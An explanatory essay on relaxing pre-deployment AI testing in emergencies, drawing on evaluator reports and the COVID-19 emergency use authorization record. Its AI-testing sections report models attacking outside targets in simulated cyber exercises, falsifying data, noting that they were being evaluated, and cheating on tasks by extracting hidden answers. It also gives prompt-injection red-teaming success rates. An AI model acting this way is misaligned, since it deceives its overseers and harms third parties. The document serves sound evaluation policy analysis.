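# When Urgency Justifies Relaxing Evaluation Standards Before Deploying AI Systems

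## What is tested before an AI model is deployed, and what would relaxing the tests mean?

AI companies test a new model before deploying it. These pre-deployment evaluations take days or weeks and show, with varying success, what the model can do and how it behaves. The delay usually does little harm, but in an emergency it may do a lot, and people will then ask whether they can skip some of the tests.

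Suppose a new infection is filling hospitals, and a health agency has a model that seems to predict from ordinary patient records who will need intensive care. Testing whether it does so reliably will take three more weeks. If the agency starts using the model today and it works, patients get three extra weeks of better care. If the model is wrong about older patients, for example, doctors will send home some who should have stayed, and it may be a while before anyone notices. Whether the agency should start today depends first of all on what the three weeks of testing involve.

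### What the tests cover

The best-known tests look for dangerous abilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that also tests models, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. It found that the most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must add protections.

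OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with that model, includes a typical test of this kind. The test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of the experts reach, and Astra scored 55.78%.

The health agency would care more about reliability in the intended use. Developers test for this in a general way. On HealthBench Professional, a set of tasks modelled on what clinicians ask of a chatbot, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after adjustment for answer length. The agency could infer very little from that score about how well Astra would pick out the patients who need intensive care. That would require a separate test, which the user of a general-purpose model will often have to build and run. Tests also need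 checking. OpenAI corrected its HealthBench figures 19 days after it published the card because it had misconfigured the first run.

Evaluators also check whether a model deceives its user or gets round restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra into simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. In some runs the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get the code accepted. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real project was involved. Such tests are less informative if the model recognises them. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, found that Astra mentioned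 being evaluated in its written reasoning in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting.

Testers also try to break through a model's safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters that block dangerous requests. This is called red-teaming. The security firm Gray Swan hid hostile instructions in material that Astra had to process, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards are hard to test because developers may still be changing them just before release, as happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) recounts that OpenAI fixed a weakness, but UK AISI could not properly test whether the final version resisted attacks. OpenAI's own red-teaming campaigns had found that it did, but outsiders had to rely on the company's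 account.

### Who runs the tests, and before which deployment

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test some models, as do outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo and SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risk.

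Outside evaluators depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested its predecessor. Even an evaluator with good access may not be free to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it still warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

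"Before deployment" is also ambiguous, because deployment can be internal (within the developer), limited (to chosen outside users) or general (to anyone). Astra went through all three. OpenAI required it to pass a set of alignment tests before internal use, and restricted that use at first. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations then got access, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Anthropic released two forms of one model at the same time. Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

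A test result can therefore be good enough for one deployment and not for another. The health agency might reasonably let thirty doctors try the model on evidence that would not justify sending it to every hospital in the country. Using a model also provides evidence about it. Anthropic judged its evidence on Mythos 5.1's alignment to be somewhat weaker than its evidence on the earlier Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less.

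### Five ways of relaxing a standard

"Testing less" can mean any of five things:

- Shortening: evaluators get one week for work that they had planned to do in four.
- Narrowing: the agency tests the model on adults and leaves out children.
- Postponing: doctors start using the model on Monday, and the remaining tests run over the next three weeks.
- Waiving: an official decides that the model can go without a security test altogether.
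- Accepting a worse result: the agency had wanted the model to catch 95% of the patients at risk, and settles for 88%.

These ways of relaxing the tests have different effects, though people tend to discuss them as if they were interchangeable. Shortening a test mainly reduces the chance of seeing rare faults. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 1,000 runs, Apollo would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no falsification, and with 100 runs, 84%. So a model can pass a small test and still have a fault that will show up daily once thousands of people use it.

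Apollo completed all of those runs within three days, so a short testing window does not always limit the number of runs. The slower work of designing new tests and interpreting the results probably suffers more. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, citing the short window and the model's awareness of testing.

Narrowing the tests leaves the results valid for the cases tested, but someone may later take "passed its tests" to cover the children who were left out.

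A postponed test can still inform a decision, as long as someone runs it and has the power to withdraw the model if it fails. Until then, users bear the risk. Ticong points out that a later review of Mythos 5.1 may still find problems, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch. A waived test never informs anyone, so if the model has the fault that the test would have found, the first evidence will come from the people it harms.

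Accepting a worse result may often be the least reckless of the five, though it sounds like the most. The agency knows that the model misses 12% of the patients at risk, so it can tell doctors and keep a second check in place. OpenAI did something similar with Astra. It found in testing that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but released the model anyway on the grounds that it followed safety restrictions more often. The company also published the finding, so people who disagree with the decision have the facts they need to argue against it.

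In practice, one kind of relaxation can become another. UK AISI had limited time with Astra and did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent, so the shortened evaluation was also narrower. With Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop and decided, without anyone having to sign a waiver, to give no formal assessment.

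### How much time outside testers get now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the closest thing to an official standard for how long testing should take. It advises giving evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, and says "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.

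The Commission gives the figure as an example of time for testing, and it covers the developer's own testers as well as outsiders. It is not a minimum waiting period before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, though it is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified.

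The most convenient source on actual practice is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles the testing windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen made the compilation with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers who need verified figures to go to the original documents. The last column of the table therefore shows which figures come directly from a developer or evaluator and which come from the compilation.

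| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Documented window | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of testing | METR for access, miclchen for testing |
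| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |
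| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |
| EU benchmark, July 2025 | any evaluation team | at least 20 business days | European Commission |

Only GPT-5's window reaches 20 business days, and only if it is measured as the four weeks between first access and release instead of the three weeks of testing. In eight of the twelve rows for models, the window is eight days or less. The rows cover different evaluators doing different jobs, so they are not good evidence of a decline from three weeks in 2025 to three days in 2026. METR had two working weeks with Mythos 5.1 in the same season that Apollo had three days with Astra.

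The three weeks the health agency would have to wait are longer than most of these outside evaluators got. Halving a typical testing window in an emergency would save about four days, so there is little time left to save in outside testing of frontier models. Saving weeks would require cutting the developer's own tests or the tests for the intended use, and the table covers neither.

Testing time can also be shorter than access time. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, but miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its actual testing window was shorter. Many windows are undisclosed. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes in detail what OpenAI gave it access to but gives no dates. The disclosed windows may not be typical, and it is hard to guess whether they are longer or shorter than the rest.

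The quality of testers' access also matters. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and try a version without the usual safeguards, and a week of testing with that access may well be more useful than a month without it. Even so, METR could not get a firm estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers, that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust and instead used other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Three more weeks of testing are worth waiting for only if the agency is likely to learn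 something from them, and that varies from test to test.

The best-documented precedent for relaxing tests in a crisis is the emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary US permission to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in a new way, during a declared emergency.

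## How does an emergency use authorization work?

An EUA requires three steps. First, a cabinet member determines that there is an emergency or the threat of one. The health secretary then declares that it justifies emergency authorizations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, can then authorize a particular drug, vaccine or test. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code, sets out the rules.

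### Origins in the fear of bioterrorism

Congress first passed section 564 in November 2003, and only for military emergencies. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies, and called for $5.6 billion to buy vaccines and stockpile other emergency products. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, traces the law to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Legislators were thinking much more about bioterrorism than about natural pandemics.

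An EUA can make it harder to learn what a product does, because people who can already get it may not volunteer for trials. This problem is older than EUAs. In the late 1980s, studies suggested that an unapproved drug called DDI might help AIDS patients who could not tolerate other medicines. Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, proposed a "parallel track" that would give these patients the drug while trials continued, and the FDA eventually agreed. Some health officials worried that the trials would lose volunteers as a result.

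The FDA used its new power sparingly at first. In 2005 it authorized an anthrax vaccine already approved for other purposes, and it issued 22 authorizations during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. By the autumn of 2021 it had issued well over 400 for COVID-19.

In 2013, between those two pandemics, Congress loosened the law. An authorization for a disease outbreak had previously required a formal public health emergency, but now requires only a significant potential for one. Congress also ended the rule that declarations expired after a year unless the health secretary renewed them.

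### From emergency to request

Three departments can determine that there is an emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that there is a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, or identify such an agent as a material threat. The Secretary of Defense can determine that there is a military emergency, and the health secretary that there is a public health emergency.

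The FDA can authorize emergency use before an emergency begins. In August 2025 the health secretary determined that there was significant potential for an emergency involving New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page, this determination allowed the agency to authorize animal drugs against the fly.

The health secretary's declaration may come on the same day as the determination or weeks later. For COVID-19 tests, both took effect on February 4, 2020. In 2026, the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense in the statute) determined on July 15 that there was an actual or potential military emergency, and the health secretary made his declaration 47 days later. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) covers drugs for acute pain in casualties, including those wounded by firearms and explosives. Congress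 had widened the military grounds in 2017, so they extend beyond attacks like the anthrax letters.

Next, a company or government body has to ask the FDA to authorize a specific product. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities*, encourages developers to send in data before any formal request, and even before an emergency. If the FDA has reviewed enough in advance, it is prepared to decide within hours or days. Much of the speed therefore comes from work that reviewers do early, which does not make the review less rigorous.

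The FDA will consider incomplete data if a developer has nothing better, but it may ask more questions or refuse authorization because of the gaps. Courts have little room to review its decision because Congress committed actions under section 564 to "agency discretion".

### The four findings

Before it authorizes a product, the FDA must reach four conclusions:

- The agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
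- It is reasonable to believe, on all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that condition.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

An approved alternative doesn't always rule out an EUA. The FDA can treat an approved drug as unavailable if there is too little of it to meet the need, and as inadequate if some patients are allergic to it or the germ may be resistant.

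The EUA requirement that a product "may be effective" differs most from ordinary practice. To approve a drug through the ordinary process, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The agency has traditionally wanted two such trials, though it can accept one with confirmatory evidence. For an EUA, the FDA considers data from controlled trials "if available". If there are none, it can rely on laboratory work, animal studies and reports of individual patients. The agency has acknowledged that this is a lower level of evidence (quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021).

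The two standards also concern different claims. For approval, the developer has to show that the drug works, while for an EUA, the FDA has to have reasonable grounds for thinking that it might. A drug that probably does nothing could meet the EUA standard, as long as the FDA has such grounds and the drug is safe enough to be worth trying.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the comparison of benefits and risks. Here too, the FDA may count benefits that are only potential. The statute requires very little evidence, with no numerical minimum and no required trial, and the FDA decides case by case how much more it needs.

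### What a drug, a vaccine and a test had to show

During COVID-19 the FDA applied the words "may be effective" very differently to different products.

The 2017 guidance lists the kinds of evidence that a drug developer should submit if it has them: how the drug is supposed to work, laboratory and animal results, support for the dose, and any experience in humans, including published case reports. None of this evidence has to come from a controlled trial. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 based on limited laboratory data and anecdotal reports from small groups of patients.

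The FDA asked for far more evidence for vaccines than for hydroxychloroquine. FDLI attributes this to the higher stakes of treating healthy people, and FDA officials called the stricter approach "EUA plus". In guidance issued in 2020, the agency said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. It also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months or more after their last dose. These requirements were much closer to those for a normal licence than to the evidence accepted for hydroxychloroquine, and the FDA mainly gave up longer follow-up.

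Developers of a diagnostic test had to show that it detected the virus when present and stayed negative when it was not. The guidance allows them to use "contrived" specimens, made by adding the test's target to a clean sample. Early in 2020 the FDA recommended at least 30 positive and 30 negative specimens for laboratory tests that detect the virus's genetic material. With so few specimens, a test that missed one infection in twenty would still detect all 30 positives about a fifth of the time. Contrived specimens also cannot reveal problems caused by a poorly taken swab.

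In the spring of 2020 the FDA went further and issued "umbrella" authorizations for whole categories of products, including some antibody tests. According to FDLI, this policy let tests onto the market before the agency had evaluated them individually. The FDA ended the umbrella policy for antibody tests in July 2020.

The statute thus permitted authorization based on a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers or on almost no clinical evidence. The FDA chose to demand more evidence for vaccines, though the statute did not require it to. The EUA standard therefore sets no fixed level of testing to copy for another technology.

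### Conditions, review and the end of an authorization

An EUA comes with conditions. For an unapproved product, the FDA must ensure, as far as practicable, that health workers and recipients know that the product is authorized for emergency use, what its significant known benefits and risks are, how much remains unknown, and what the alternatives are. Recipients must also be told that they can refuse the product and what may happen if they do.

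A fact sheet a few pages long usually conveys this information. The FDA recommends writing the version for professionals with the least-trained health worker in mind. Use under an EUA does not count as a clinical investigation, so the FDA's ordinary rules on informed consent do not apply.

The FDA must also set conditions for monitoring and reporting harm. Some reports go to existing systems such as the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Manufacturers must keep records and let the agency see them.

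The FDA can choose to add other conditions. It may restrict who distributes a product, who administers it and which patients get it, much as an AI developer can restrict a model to vetted users. It may also require the collection of data on whether the product works.

It is odd that this last condition is optional. The mandatory reports may reveal that a product harms people, but doctors may use an ineffective product for a long time without producing evidence that it doesn't work, because many patients recover anyway and there is no comparison group. For an approved product in a new use, even the conditions on reporting harm are optional. The FDA encourages developers to run controlled trials alongside an EUA, but the statute does not require the FDA to insist on them.

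The FDA can also waive some of its other rules, including those on manufacturing practice and prescriptions. It must publish a notice of each authorization and explain its reasons. The notice for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine appeared 39 days after the authorization, on January 19, 2021 (Federal Register, 2025).

After that, the FDA must review each EUA periodically. If one has lasted more than a year, the FDA must give the developer a written explanation of the obstacles to approval and what each side should do about them. The FDA may revise or revoke an EUA if the emergency has passed, if the four findings no longer hold, or for other public health reasons. New evidence that a drug does not work or a bad factory inspection would be a good reason to do so. Otherwise, the EUA lasts as long as the declaration behind it. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page lists the end date for COVID-19 drugs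 as June 29, 2027.

During COVID-19, the European Union relied mainly on a different instrument, the conditional marketing authorisation, which is an actual licence granted on incomplete data. The medicine must address an unmet need, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and having it now must be worth the added uncertainty. The company must also be likely to supply the missing data. The licence lasts one year, and the company has to apply to renew it and carry out specified studies. These requirements tie the permission to the missing evidence more tightly than section 564 does, and the process need not be much slower. The EU authorized Pfizer's vaccine ten days after the FDA did. For its emergency use listing, the World Health Organization assesses an unlicensed vaccine, drug or test so that United Nations agencies can buy it and countries with small regulators can rely on the assessment.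 The listing does not permit sales, which each government must still decide whether to allow.

### Who bears the loss

Some people will be harmed by products that the FDA authorized on thin evidence. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the manufacturer usually does not have to pay for these injuries. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing from a health policy research organisation, explains that Congress feared companies would be reluctant to make emergency products if people could sue over injuries.

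The health secretary activates the PREP Act's protection from lawsuits with a declaration separate from the one for EUAs. According to *PREP Act Questions and Answers* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, this protection generally covers those who develop, make, test, distribute or administer the product. The only exception is willful misconduct, so an injured person cannot sue a company for carelessness.

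That person can instead apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which is much less generous than the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) for routine vaccines. The table draws on KFF, official figures in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), and a July press release from the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026).

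| | Routine vaccines (VICP) | Emergency products (CICP) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters of a federal court | Health department staff |
| Time limit for claims | 3 years | 1 year |
| Proof | Causation presumed for listed injuries; otherwise more likely than not | Compelling evidence of direct causation; no list of presumed injuries for COVID-19 |
| Appeal | To a judge, then an appeals court | Internal reconsideration only |
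| Legal fees | Usually paid, even if the claim fails | Not paid |
| Pain and suffering | Paid, up to a cap | Not paid |
| Decided claims found eligible | 48%, through fiscal year 2025 | 1.5% of COVID-19 claims, to June 2026 |

The low CICP figure in the last row is poor evidence that COVID-19 products rarely injured people. HRSA, the agency that runs the program, had decided 7,407 COVID-19 claims by June 1, 2026 and found 109 eligible. It rejected 2,633 because they missed the one-year deadline and 2,944 because it never received the medical records. It decided only about 1,570 claims on the medical evidence, and found about 7% of those eligible. The 14,152 claims filed don't show that injuries were common either, since anyone can file a claim and an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause.

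The program was also not designed for a pandemic. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 491 claims in the program's first decade and 13,333 in response to COVID-19. In June 2026, nearly half of the COVID-19 claims were still undecided. Most awards are small. KFF found that 60 of the 81 paid by the time of its briefing were under $10,000, though one was for $5.9 million.

People have argued over this arrangement from the beginning. Supporters of the PREP Act thought that companies would not take part without it. FDLI recounts that Senate Democrats called the liability shield a "Christmas present to the drug industry" at the expense of ordinary Americans. In *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*, the Congressional Research Service judged that the act restricted victims' ability to recover damages more than most federal laws limiting lawsuits do, and noted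 that the compensation fund would have money only if Congress chose to provide it.

The critics now disagree about how to handle injury claims. The Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), a campaign group, supports bills that would let people sue over COVID-19 vaccine injuries. Doggett, a Democrat, and his Republican colleague Lloyd Smucker would keep a compensation scheme but move COVID-19 vaccine claims to the VICP. The health department itself plans to list injuries that it would presume COVID-19 products had caused, as Fierce Pharma reported in *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

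The argument for giving manufacturers some protection is fairly strong. Before Congress created the VICP in 1986, lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the vaccine market and led the rest to raise prices. A company has even more reason to hesitate when asked to supply millions of people with a product it has not finished testing. This supports limiting lawsuits, but it does not justify a one-year deadline or the lack of an appeal. The VICP also shields manufacturers from most lawsuits, yet it compensates a far larger share of applicants. If the public wants a product before the usual evidence is available, it seems fair that the public should pay when the product injures someone.

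## What happened to products authorized in a hurry?

The FDA authorized 393 products for COVID-19 between January 2020 and January 22, 2021. By October 2021 it had revoked 17 of those authorizations, or about 4%. These counts come from Moshkovits and Shepshelovich's research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine, *Emergency Use Authorizations of medical products for COVID-19*, which also records the evidence behind each product.

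| Class | Authorized | Evidence cited | Revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 329 | 77% comparison with a test already authorized; 14% laboratory studies | 8 (2%) |
| Medical devices | 54 | 59% none specified; 37% laboratory data | 7 (13%) |
| Drugs and vaccines | 10 | 70% mostly randomized trials | 2 (20%) |

The FDA made ten of the 17 revocations because the product was ineffective or unsafe, and the median revocation came after 230 days. CIDRAP's *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds*, a news summary of the letter, reports nine revoked tests, which would make 18 revocations, but the letter's abstract reports eight.

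The 4% figure is the share of products whose authorization the FDA revoked. The share that failed may be different, because the FDA has to learn that a product is faulty before it can act. It revoked a larger share of the drugs and vaccines, which had the best evidence, than of the devices, most of which had none on record. That may be chance, since it revoked only two of the ten drugs and vaccines, but people also probably study a new drug more closely than a new brand of face mask.

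The evidence for most of the tests was also weaker than it looks. If an authorized test misses one infection in ten, a new test can match its results perfectly and miss the same infections. According to CIDRAP, Moshkovits and Shepshelovich thought such evidence was reasonable at the start of a pandemic, when doctors urgently need tests, but wanted the FDA to consider asking for more evidence once several tests were on sale.

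### The testing delay of February 2020

Strict rules did harm too, and the clearest example came in the first weeks of the pandemic.

On February 4, 2020, the FDA authorized the first COVID-19 test, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after receiving the complete application. Ten public health laboratories had reported trouble with one component by February 10, and 26 had by February 12. A control sample that should have tested negative was testing positive, so the laboratories knew not to rely on the kits. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault.

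The laboratories had caught the problem quickly, but they had no other authorized test to use until February 29. The FDA was slow to realise this, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog. The FDA assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were testing. On February 21 the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, and assured it that these and the CDC's own laboratories were enough.

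Other laboratories could have helped fill the gap. For decades, including during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the FDA had chosen not to regulate most tests that laboratories develop for their own use. For COVID-19, it required these tests to have an EUA. On February 24 the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to drop the requirement, and it refused. Gibbs and Javitt, in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization) System*, argue that competent laboratories were ready to start and that the FDA's policy blocked them for several crucial weeks.

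Gibbs and Javitt are lawyers who represent test makers, so they are not neutral, but what happened next supports their argument. On February 29 the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing as soon as they had validated a test and notified the agency, and gave them 15 business days to apply for authorization. Seven laboratories used this policy within a week, and 245 had used it by May 11.

Developers faced obstacles besides the rules. To validate a test, a developer needs samples that contain the virus, and most could not get any until mid-to-late March. In the inspector general's survey, 77% of developers who had tried to get samples found it at least somewhat challenging. Many laboratories also did not know they could apply for an EUA. If the FDA had dropped its requirement on February 4, the best-equipped laboratories would probably have started sooner, while many others would still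 have been waiting for samples. It is hard to say how many infections went unnoticed because of the rule itself.

Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later analysed 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82. Gibbs and Javitt object that a "validation problem" can mean missing paperwork, and that the figure is weak evidence of how often the tests gave wrong answers. Their objection seems fair, so 82 is better read as an upper limit on the number of bad tests in that group. Patients may still have received wrong results from a faulty test for weeks or months before the FDA got to its application.

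The FDA remained strict in some cases. In May 2020 it halted a Seattle study in which people collected their own samples at home, because the study had no emergency use authorization. The researchers had applied for one several weeks earlier, and had run about 8,500 tests and found dozens of undiagnosed cases.

### Antibody tests

The FDA relaxed its requirements most for antibody tests, which detect signs of a past infection in the blood. From March 16, 2020, a company could sell one without an emergency use authorization, as long as it validated the test itself, notified the FDA and supplied certain information with the product. The agency wanted its reviewers to concentrate on diagnostic tests, because antibody tests cannot diagnose a current infection and had been of limited use in earlier emergencies.

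By the end of April, companies were selling 164 antibody tests under this policy. Many performed badly. Some sellers claimed that their tests could diagnose COVID-19, or that the FDA had approved them, when it had approved none. The FDA had judged the tests' risk by the purpose they suited, mainly research, but some buyers were using them for other purposes or planning to.

On May 4 the FDA told commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. By then it had reviewed only 12 of the tests on the market. It also arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the products independently. One FDA official believed this was the first time the US government had formally tested diagnostic products and used the results to regulate them. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated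 lacked adequate performance data.

By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of those allowed on the market. The count of 17 revocations includes almost none of these removals, because a test sold without an authorization has none to revoke. The FDA revoked only eight authorizations for tests of any kind in the period that Moshkovits and Shepshelovich studied.

FDA review did not guarantee a good test either. In June 2020 the agency revoked its authorization of an antibody test made by Chembio because of concerns about the test's accuracy. Not every revocation should be counted as a failure, though. Earlier that month the FDA had revoked its authorization of Chembio's Zika test because, according to the agency's archive, the company had obtained ordinary clearance for the product and no longer needed emergency permission.

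The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the FDA's efforts to make tests available had sometimes reduced their quality, and that problematic tests reach the market when nobody reviews them first. FDA officials have since said publicly that the March policy on antibody tests was flawed.

Looser rules also made more work for reviewers. The FDA decided to consider every application it received, and in each of three consecutive months it got more than 100, about as many as the responsible division normally handles in a year. Most were poor, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. Staff spent their time helping inexperienced companies fix weak applications, while other developers waited weeks or months for an answer. In May the FDA began declining applications that were incomplete or for tests that would add little capacity.

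### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, 2020, President Trump said at a press conference that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug also used for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, could be a "game changer". Nine days later, the FDA authorized it and the closely related chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

In its memorandum on revoking the authorization, the FDA (2020) listed what it had known in March. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. In France, viral load fell faster in 20 patients given hydroxychloroquine than in a non-randomized comparison group. The FDA thought it reasonable to believe that less virus would mean better recovery. Doctors also knew the drugs' side effects from long use and could watch for them in hospital.

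Parasidis and colleagues, who are law professors, give a less favourable account of the March evidence. They cite a randomised pilot study of 30 patients that found little or no effect. The FDA did not mention this study when it summarised its original reasons.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency that funds emergency medicines, requested the authorization. Its director, Rick Bright, later filed a whistleblower complaint alleging relentless political pressure. He had stated in the application that BARDA was making the request only because officials had directed it to. He also said he had pursued an EUA to head off a plan by the health department's leaders to give people much wider access to the drugs. If so, the authorization was the more cautious of his two options.

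The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, published emails in which television hosts promoted the drug to White House staff. The health secretary also wrote to the head of the FDA about the drug after one host mentioned it on air. It is difficult to know how much this affected the decision. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it harder to supply lupus patients and trials, and the FDA cited this too.

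The best evidence came in June from RECOVERY, a British trial run by Oxford University, which randomly assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7% of the patients on the drug had died, compared with 23.5% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the relative death rate ran from 0.98 to 1.26, so the results were consistent with anything from about a 2% reduction in deaths to a 26% increase. In a separate randomized trial of 150 patients, the drug did not clear the virus any faster.

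FDA reviewers also reexamined the laboratory studies from March. Researchers had tried to show that a safe dose would be strong enough by comparing the concentration that stopped the virus in a dish with the much higher concentration that builds up in the lungs. The reviewers argued that only the free drug outside the cells should count, and that the authorized doses would produce far too little of it. A dose large enough to work would have been too toxic. This objection didn't depend on a new trial, so someone with the right expertise could have raised it before the authorization.

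Hospitals' reports on their own patients were much less useful. By late May the federal stockpile had sent state and local authorities about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine. Nobody knew how many of those courses patients had taken, and BARDA had received outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Of these patients, 31.7% had died, but BARDA had no comparison group and so could not tell whether the drug had contributed to the deaths.

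Reports of side effects had the same weakness. Reviewers found 109 cases of serious heart problems among COVID-19 patients taking either drug, 25 of them fatal, but could not calculate how common such problems were. Most of these patients had also taken other drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm.

The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. Hydroxychloroquine remained approved for other conditions, so doctors could still prescribe it. Most of the political pressure that the House panel documented came after the revocation. Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, pressed the FDA's commissioner to authorize the drug again, and a volunteer in his office drafted a new application for a Michigan hospital group to submit. The FDA turned down the application in August.

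### The mRNA vaccines

The FDA also withstood political pressure before it authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. In September 2020 it sent its draft guidance to the White House, where officials objected to the two-month follow-up period. By then, the requirement would clearly push any authorization past the presidential election in November.

The White House held up the guidance for weeks. Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that he had opposed any change because the press would report it and the public would trust the vaccines less. On October 6 the FDA put the two-month requirement in an appendix to briefing papers, without asking permission. Later that day the White House approved the full guidance.

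It probably helped that the FDA had settled on a standard before it saw the results. An official who wanted a quicker decision had to argue openly for less safety data, which is harder than pressing for a favourable reading of one product's results.

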